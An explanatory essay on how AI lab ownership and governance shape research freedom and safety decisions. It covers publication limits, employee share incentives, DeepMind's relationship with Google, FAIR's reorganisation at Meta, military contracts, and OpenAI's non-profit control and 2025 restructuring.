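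Lehane's reply is a reasonable defense of not starting a study, because no company has to pay to study every question outsiders would like answered, and the long-run effects of such a new technology are hard to forecast. It is a much weaker defense of stopping a study because of what it might find. One of the newspaper's sources described the rule as releasing nothing about a problem until the company had a solution, which would mean that the public learned about the hardest problems last.

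Anthropic has released some findings that reflect badly on its product, though nobody outside the company knows what it has decided not to release. Saunders cites a paper on users who let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude did not finish their tasks much faster and understood the work less well. Saunders also notes that Anthropic has built part of its brand on publishing bad results, so publishing them hurts it less than it would hurt a rival.

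DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence both have technically trained founders, but DeepSeek is far more open. A leader's academic background is therefore a poor predictor of how open a lab will be.

### What scientists may say after they leave

Rules on papers cover only finished research, but employment contracts can also limit what scientists say about their employer. Many of Google DeepMind's staff in London signed a clause with no end date that forbade them to disparage the company. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that dozens of them had joined an internal discussion of the clause. One said that speaking out was often the only way the public learned about harms (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Another thought the clause intimidated people even if no court would enforce it.

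Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon, then publicly criticized the company despite the clause. In the first week of November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized Google after leaving, according to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). Google had already changed its contracts for new employees, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers wanted the older ones rewritten too. They had good reason, because Google could withdraw its promise more easily than it could reverse a change to the contract.

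OpenAI used a stronger threat, requiring departing employees from at least 2019 to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from the agreements.

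### Shares and the date of a release

Shares also influence researchers while they are employed. Most AI labs pay their researchers partly in shares or in options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Researchers usually earn a grant over several years and forfeit any part they haven't yet earned if they leave. While a company is private, they can generally sell their shares only when it arranges a sale to investors. In one such sale, in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

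Such a sale can give a researcher a personal financial interest in a model's release date. Suppose a researcher holds 10,000 options to buy shares at $60 each, and the company plans to release a new model in May and hold an employee share sale in June. If the model comes out on time, investors will pay $100 a share, and the researcher will gain 10,000 × ($100 − $60) = $400,000. If the company delays the model until September for more safety tests, investors will pay only $80 a share in June, and this 20% lower price will halve the researcher's gain to $200,000.

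Now suppose the researcher believes that releasing the model without the extra tests carries a 5% risk of a serious accident later in the year, which would make the options worthless. If the researcher can sell in June, before any accident happens, the early release is still worth $200,000 more than the delayed one. If the company instead makes everyone wait until the following June, and the price by then is $100 unless there has been an accident, the early release is worth 95% of $400,000, or $380,000. The delayed release is worth $400,000, so the researcher gains $20,000 from the delay.

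| | Early release | Release after more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher sells this June | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Researcher must wait until next June | $380,000 | $400,000 |

A lab that wanted its researchers to speak up about risks could therefore make them hold their shares for longer. This would work only for harms that lower the share price, because an accident that hurt outsiders but cost the company nothing would leave the researchers' options worth just as much. Going public may make the problem worse. Employees of a listed company can eventually sell their shares on most trading days, so a worried researcher could sell instead of objecting, within the limits of insider-trading law.

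It is hard to tell how much such sums affect decisions. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. A large sale of employee shares was pending, but many staff may simply have thought the board was wrong. Wealth can also make people more independent, because a researcher who has already sold enough shares can afford to resign. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers, probably among the best-paid employees in the industry, were leading a revolt at their own companies. Even so, a typical researcher with a large grant of unsold shares has far more to lose from a delay than Stern's biologists had to lose from a secretive employer.

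### When secrecy protects safety

Labs often say that they withhold results for safety, and sometimes this is clearly right. A paper that explains how to get a model to help with a cyberattack could do harm as soon as it appears. Publishing details of how to train a stronger model could also help less careful developers move faster, leaving everyone less time to work on safeguards.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern that people would use it to produce misleading text. The company had little revenue to protect at the time. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been excessive, but OpenAI gave a reason for it and relented when the evidence did not support that reason.

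The secrecy around GPT-4 is harder to judge than the reported cases at DeepMind and OpenAI, because the details that would help a reckless developer are mostly the ones that would help a competitor. Publishing the number of women who use ChatGPT, an estimate of how much electricity it needs, or a poor test score for one of Google's models would not help anyone build a weapon. Briefly delaying research on flaws in OpenAI's models would give the company time to fix them, but that is no reason to withhold the research permanently.

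A lab with a real safety concern could show its results to outside evaluators and let them tell the public what matters. In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab would carry its secrets to another. The safeguards under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

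Those measures deal with leaks and would not require a lab to edit anyone's conclusions. The harder cases involve information that is both a trade secret and necessary for judging a model's risk. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that such information can lead to arguments and redactions. Evaluators are in a weak position in these arguments because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

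## Research laboratories inside Google and Meta

A laboratory inside Google or Meta does not have to look for investors, because the parent company's advertising profits can cover its losses for years. Its scientists can work on problems that may never lead to a product. But the parent company owns the laboratory, so it can choose the managers, set the budget, and merge or close the laboratory without the scientists' consent.

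The parent's other shareholders have little say either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. T, the shortfall an owner will tolerate in the inequality G + T > C + L, therefore depends largely on what these three people want. They can be more patient than the stock market but can also change their minds quickly.

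### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The company had earned almost nothing when Google bought it in 2014. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* puts the price at $600 million, while a tianpan.co review (2026) of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives $650 million.

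The founders also got Google to promise that it would keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and set up an ethics board to oversee the work. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it had restrained anyone. The promises were also hard to enforce, because Google now owned DeepMind, and the founders, who might have had a claim as sellers, had become Google employees.

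### The talks on independence

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* The founders argued that a non-profit form was the right way to control such powerful technology.

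Under the proposed partial spin-off of DeepMind, Google could have kept most of the shares and stayed in control. Under the other proposal, DeepMind would have become a non-profit and Google would have been only a donor or a customer, with whatever rights it could write into a contract.

Google ended the talks in late April 2021, most likely because DeepMind had become useful. Google's products already used WaveNet, DeepMind's system for generating speech, and DeepMind had built features for Android phones. If DeepMind had become a non-profit, Google would have been paying for research that it could no longer direct or keep to itself. DeepMind also had little bargaining power because no other funder was covering its costs. The founders had wanted independent oversight, but after the talks, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

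TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports Mallaby's claim that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with Jim Simons, the mathematician who made a fortune from computerized trading. A successful fund could have given DeepMind an income from outside Google's budget, but Google owned DeepMind and so would have owned the fund's profits too.

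### AlphaFold and patient funding

Google refused DeepMind independence but funded it generously. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what they agreed to pay.

The best-known result of this patience is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind began working on the problem in 2016. It trained a neural network on known structures to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

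Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is

**GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4**

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimeter) of their measured position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. AlphaFold won in 2018, but its median score on the hardest proteins was just under 60, which was too inaccurate for most biologists. A team under John Jumper redesigned the system, and in 2020 it scored 87 on that category. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and gave away predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins the following year. Hassabis and Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

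A less patient owner might have ended the AlphaFold project after 2018, when DeepMind had won the contest but still had nothing to sell. But AlphaFold also took little computing power to train. DeepMind said the 2020 version needed the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. The project is good evidence that Google would pay a team of scientists for years without revenue, but weaker evidence that it would support research that needed the chips its main products were using.

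The science program has continued. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to apply AI to drug discovery, and Hassabis runs it. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Hassabis says that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived, so a neural network may be able to learn the underlying pattern. If he is right, AlphaFold's method should work in many other fields. Google has found it harder to keep the scientists. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left for Anthropic in 2026, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

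### From research to Gemini

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the search business. According to Mallaby, Hassabis's reaction was "This is war". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up progress in AI.

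Hassabis became chief executive of the combined group, Google DeepMind, gaining people and influence just as the chance of independence disappeared. He organized researchers into "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry. Scientists who had worked on separate projects now shared code and worked toward set goals, mainly for Gemini, Google's family of language models. The new approach worked commercially. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

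Pichai had meanwhile begun to move control of Gemini closer to himself. In June 2025 he gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, responsible for getting models into products faster. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and would report to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

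On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody now holds the chief executive title. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day, and investors may have been reacting as much to his departure as to Hassabis's change of role.

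Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, says the change means little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports Google's explanation that Hassabis had been withdrawing from management for a year to return to science. Google also says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy and its London base. But three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

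Both accounts are plausible, since Hassabis may have wanted to go and Pichai may have wanted tighter control. By then, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and some engineers blamed managers for neglecting coding ability. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, thought that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other lines of research, as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). If Shipper is right, Hassabis's research goals had diverged from the parent company's commercial needs, and those needs determined who would run Gemini.

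DeepMind is still led by a scientist, Kavukcuoglu, who studied under the AI researcher Yann LeCun at New York University, started DeepMind's deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet. He told staff in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available to the public.

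### FAIR, an academic laboratory at Facebook

Facebook, which had also tried to buy DeepMind, opened its own laboratory in December 2013. Zuckerberg hired LeCun to run it, and LeCun kept his professorship at New York University. The lab, now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), set out to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all", as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. It opened a Paris office in 2015 and later had about 1,000 employees.

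FAIR was academic in its daily work as well as its hiring. A researcher who left in 2021 told Goldman that scientists could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to their manager "and just do it". William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research there in 2019, compared the work to being a professor with more computing power and much better pay.

FAIR gave away much of what it made, including PyTorch, software that researchers around the world use to build neural networks. This cost Facebook very little because it sold advertising, and a company that used PyTorch to build a better image-recognition system took no customers from it. AT&T had been in a similar position when other industries used Bell Labs' transistor. FAIR's work also helped Facebook tag friends in photographs and find extremist posts.

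### How Meta reorganized FAIR

In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, and many researchers left. FAIR regained its importance in February 2023 with Llama, a language model whose weights outside researchers could use. A second version that July was also free for most businesses. But more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left within six months, many after a fight with another Meta team over computing power. Two of them later founded Mistral, a French AI company.

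In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and its generative AI product team into a single group, and the product team took over Llama. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams, though Meta would not comment on that. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. LeCun denied that the lab was dying and called it "a new beginning". He said a separate product team would leave FAIR free to work on long-term questions.

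His argument was reasonable, but that summer Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old entrepreneur. FAIR would answer to Wang, as would the products, data center and infrastructure teams, according to Tom's Hardware. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new organization. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts spared TBD Lab, which included many of Meta's expensive new recruits, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

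LeCun's plan to leave Meta became public in November 2025, and he started his own company, AMI Labs. He had said for years that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and he kept saying so while Meta spent billions on them. Meta let its chief AI scientist disagree in public, which many companies would not allow, but it did not let him decide how to allocate its computing power.

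Meta made its cuts while spending more on AI than ever. The inequality G + T > C + L explains how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory has a wage bill of $100 million a year and uses chips that cost another $100 million, while its research earns the parent $50 million. The shortfall is $150 million, and an owner who will tolerate $200 million keeps it open. Then chatbots become popular, and product teams could earn $300 million with the same chips. The laboratory now costs its parent $400 million, counting what the chips could have earned elsewhere, and the shortfall is $350 million. An owner who still tolerates only $200 million would close it, even if the owner's profits had grown a lot.

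Chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and experienced researchers were scarcer still. This probably explains why Google and Meta both turned their laboratories toward products within about a year of ChatGPT's release, even though Google had bought its laboratory and Meta had built its own.

In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer science professor at Berkeley, as vice president of AI research, along with colleagues from Virtue AI, a safety start-up she had co-founded. Song described the next frontier as "economically valuable" agents (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). About three months later Meta let the Virtue AI recruits go. A spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said the company was still working on safety and alignment (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). The two sides may simply have worked badly together, so the episode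 is weak evidence of Meta's view of safety research, but it shows how quickly a parent company can reverse a decision about who does its research.

Meta still releases some open models. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company released a new family of them in September 2026, together with an assistant called Muse. Free models can serve a company that earns its money from advertising, so Meta kept releasing them after its researchers lost the freedom to choose their projects.

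### What the laboratories could refuse

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract lapse and publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the announcement. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Eleven years earlier, DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, but Hassabis did not hold Google to it. He may have changed his mind as AI became more important to national defense, or he may have had no power to keep the ban.

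In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, of DeepMind's safety team, spent months arguing against the deal inside the company, tried to enlist Dean, and resigned in June. Google said it still agreed that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance, or control weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". His complaint is understandable, because under "any lawful purpose" the government buying the service largely sets the limits.

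The protest failed partly because refusing had become more expensive for Google. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so Google would have lost business to its rivals if it had refused. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon told the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

In May 2026, DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognize two unions. They wanted Google to restore the weapons ban, set up independent ethics oversight and give them the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks, as Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

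The talks went badly, and on November 12 the unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to order a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn (2026) puts the figure at 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* and says a vote is coming soon.

Winning recognition might not give the staff what they want. A union recognized through the committee has a legal right to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, unless the employer agrees to discuss more. Google could recognize the unions, negotiate over pay and still refuse to talk about weapons. The staff would then have to rely on threatening to leave, which is a serious threat when rivals are hiring.

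### A parent's cash or a charter

The best argument for having a rich parent company is that outside investors also make demands. A non-profit controlled OpenAI in 2024, but OpenAI still took money on the condition that it change its structure. DeepMind faced no such condition while it worked on AlphaFold. Google also depends less on any one model. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without them because it has its own chips, cloud business and popular products. Google can therefore afford to have some of its scientists work on subjects such as proteins.

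Several former FAIR researchers saw nothing wrong with its decline. Falcon called the early years a "honeymoon period" and the return to products a natural evolution. Another expected open-ended research to come back once companies needed new ideas, which he thought was why they kept such teams. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, said companies that want fundamental research should give money to universities "with no strings attached", and that industrial laboratories should work closely with product teams.

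In making this proposal, Meijer concedes the main argument against relying on a parent company, which is that research is secure only when the company cannot take the money back. Meta is carrying out a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). FAIR would have needed only a tiny part of that to continue as it was in 2019. It lost its freedom because Zuckerberg wanted something else, and nobody at FAIR had the right to overrule him.

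A charter alone would have left DeepMind dependent on Google's money. If Google had agreed to a non-profit structure in 2021, DeepMind would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and far more once it began training large language models. Google could have attached conditions to every payment. A charter might have done more to protect the military ban. Google gave up little by keeping the ban in 2014, and breaking it became valuable only when the Pentagon wanted to buy. Independent directors with a duty to keep the ban could at least have refused the contract, although Google could have responded by cutting DeepMind's funding.

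After 27 years at Google, Dean set up his new company, Discovery Loop, as a public benefit corporation. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He told the New York Times that outside a public company his team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. However, Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power.

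## OpenAI: a non-profit in control of a business

OpenAI has roughly the structure that DeepMind's founders wanted from Google, with a non-profit in legal control of the business. The non-profit created a company in 2019 to attract investors and reorganized it in 2025 to attract more, giving up some of its rights each time. In November 2023, the non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

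### Why donations were not enough

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Their first announcement described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

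In 2017 OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its budget. DeepMind, funded by Google, spent about $442 million in total that year. OpenAI's researchers were finding that their systems improved with more computing power, so they expected the bill to keep rising. A non-profit has no shares to sell, and OpenAI had no revenue to repay a loan. It therefore had to rely on donations, and few donors will give one laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars every year.

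The founders started discussing a for-profit company in 2017. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and control of it, and the others refused. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI lost one of its largest donors.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 the non-profit set up a company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. OpenAI called the arrangement "capped profit" because each investor's return had an upper limit, a fixed multiple of the money put in. Anything above the limit went to the non-profit. In simplified form,

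**N = V − (R1 + R2 + … + Rn)**

where N is what the non-profit receives, V is everything the company ever pays out to its owners, and R1 to Rn are the returns of the individual investors. For each investor,

**R = the smaller of s × V and m × I**

where s is the investor's share of the payouts, I is the investment, and m is the multiple at which the cap applies.

OpenAI reportedly capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million for a 10% share could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the company paid out $4 billion in all, the investor would receive $400 million, which is below the cap. The investor would reach the cap when payouts totaled $10 billion. If they totaled $100 billion, an uncapped 10% share would bring $10 billion, but this investor would still receive $1 billion, and the other $9 billion would go to the non-profit.

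The cap limited the first investors' returns only if OpenAI earned them more than 100 times their investment, which very few start-ups do. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. But in 2023 it reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times the investment into one of more than 600 times within ten years.

The non-profit's board still ran the company, and investors had no vote on who its directors were. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had promised about $13 billion by 2023. Its license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which the non-profit reserved the right to govern.

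### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff.

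On Friday, November 17, the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led complaints about his honesty and his handling of safety and commercial decisions. The directors told Microsoft only shortly before announcing the dismissal and gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher.

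Murati became interim chief executive. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday night it instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

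Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but their case would probably have been weak because the directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors' returns. Microsoft's threat was much stronger. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a license to use the existing technology, and was offering jobs to the staff. If they had accepted, the non-profit would still have controlled the company, but almost no employees would have remained.

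Late on November 21 the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. In March 2024 Altman returned to the board with three new directors. NTD lists them as Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Sutskever left OpenAI that May.

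The directors had the legal right to hold out, and nobody had overruled them. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission. But directors who wanted AI to be developed more carefully would have gained little if the whole staff had moved to Microsoft, whose own directors answer to shareholders.

The crisis is good evidence that staff and a large partner can defeat a board that has every formal power, but weaker evidence that profit motives overrode safety concerns. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that even employees who weren't thinking about their shares had reason to side with Altman.

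### The plan to end the non-profit's control

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. A board that investors had not chosen had nearly destroyed their investment, so in the late 2024 funding round they insisted on a more conventional structure.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the business on its own. The non-profit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would own shares in the business but have no more power than any other minority shareholder.

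OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets, ran his own investigation. Former employees and advocacy groups campaigned against the plan in a coalition called Not For Private Gain.

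In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on October 28. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Capped profit, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
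|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Runs the company | None beyond its shares | Appoints all directors of the business and can halt a release |
| Mission against profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on the rest |
| Non-profit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
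| Control of AGI | Non-profit | Business | Business, subject to the non-profit's safety powers |

The attorneys general obtained twenty concessions, without which the non-profit would have lost control of the business entirely. It still ended up with less authority than it had when it dismissed Altman.

### What the attorneys general secured

The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock in the business, which, unlike Anthropic's Class N shares, carries the power to choose directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint those directors. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new classes of stock with votes on directors.

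The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can shareholders with two-thirds of the votes. Not For Private Gain points to a clause in the company's certificate that lets them remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, reaching two-thirds without it would take about 90% of the remaining shares. That would be very hard, although the clause may still discourage a director from annoying every large investor at once.

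On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance mission and profit like the directors of any public benefit corporation. Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost $2 billion in sales and slightly lower the risk of a serious accident. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could decide that the money mattered more. OpenAI's board may not count the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders. It could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the customers, because both arguments concern the mission. A board that wanted to release the model could therefore usually find a permissible reason.

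The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's safety decisions. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the board of the business, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee used to be less independent. OpenAI listed Altman as a member when Kolter joined in August 2024, and Altman left the following month.

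The Foundation's directors are responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission and can dismiss the business's directors, but at the time of the restructuring all of them except Kolter sat on both boards. The agreements require the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its own board within a year, and directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors felt loyal mainly to the business, the power to appoint them would be "effectively meaningless".

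The memorandum provides an enforcer who is not a shareholder, which Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does not. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior managers of the business must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and it must pay for the experts the office hires to review the change. The business must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

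### The non-profit's share before and after

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

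If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion to its owners, and the Foundation still holds 26% and never qualifies for the warrant, the Foundation will receive $260 billion. Under the capped-profit arrangement, investors and employees would have taken about 98% of the payouts until they reached their caps, and the non-profit would have received the rest. The amount the non-profit would have received depends on the sum of those caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

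| Sum of all the caps | Non-profit under capped profit | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $740 billion | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $980 billion or more | $20 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, the non-profit gained from the change only if the caps added up to more than $740 billion. If total payouts were higher, the old arrangement would look better, because once investors had reached fixed caps, every further dollar would have gone to the non-profit, while now 74 cents of it goes to other shareholders. The founders intended the caps for this case, in which AGI makes one company extraordinarily rich. But the Foundation's 26% is worth a lot even if OpenAI is only an ordinary success, and the Foundation can use it without waiting for investors to reach their caps.

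Owning more of the business also changes the Foundation's incentives, because its safety committee may now lower the value of the Foundation's main asset if it halts a release. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, because its 15-year deadline rewards speed.

### OpenAI's case and its critics'

OpenAI mainly argues that its mission needs more money than the old structure could attract. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) said the change would let the company raise the capital it needed and let the non-profit's resources grow with the business. After the deal closed, Taylor (2025) called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation pledged an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to protect society from AI's risks.

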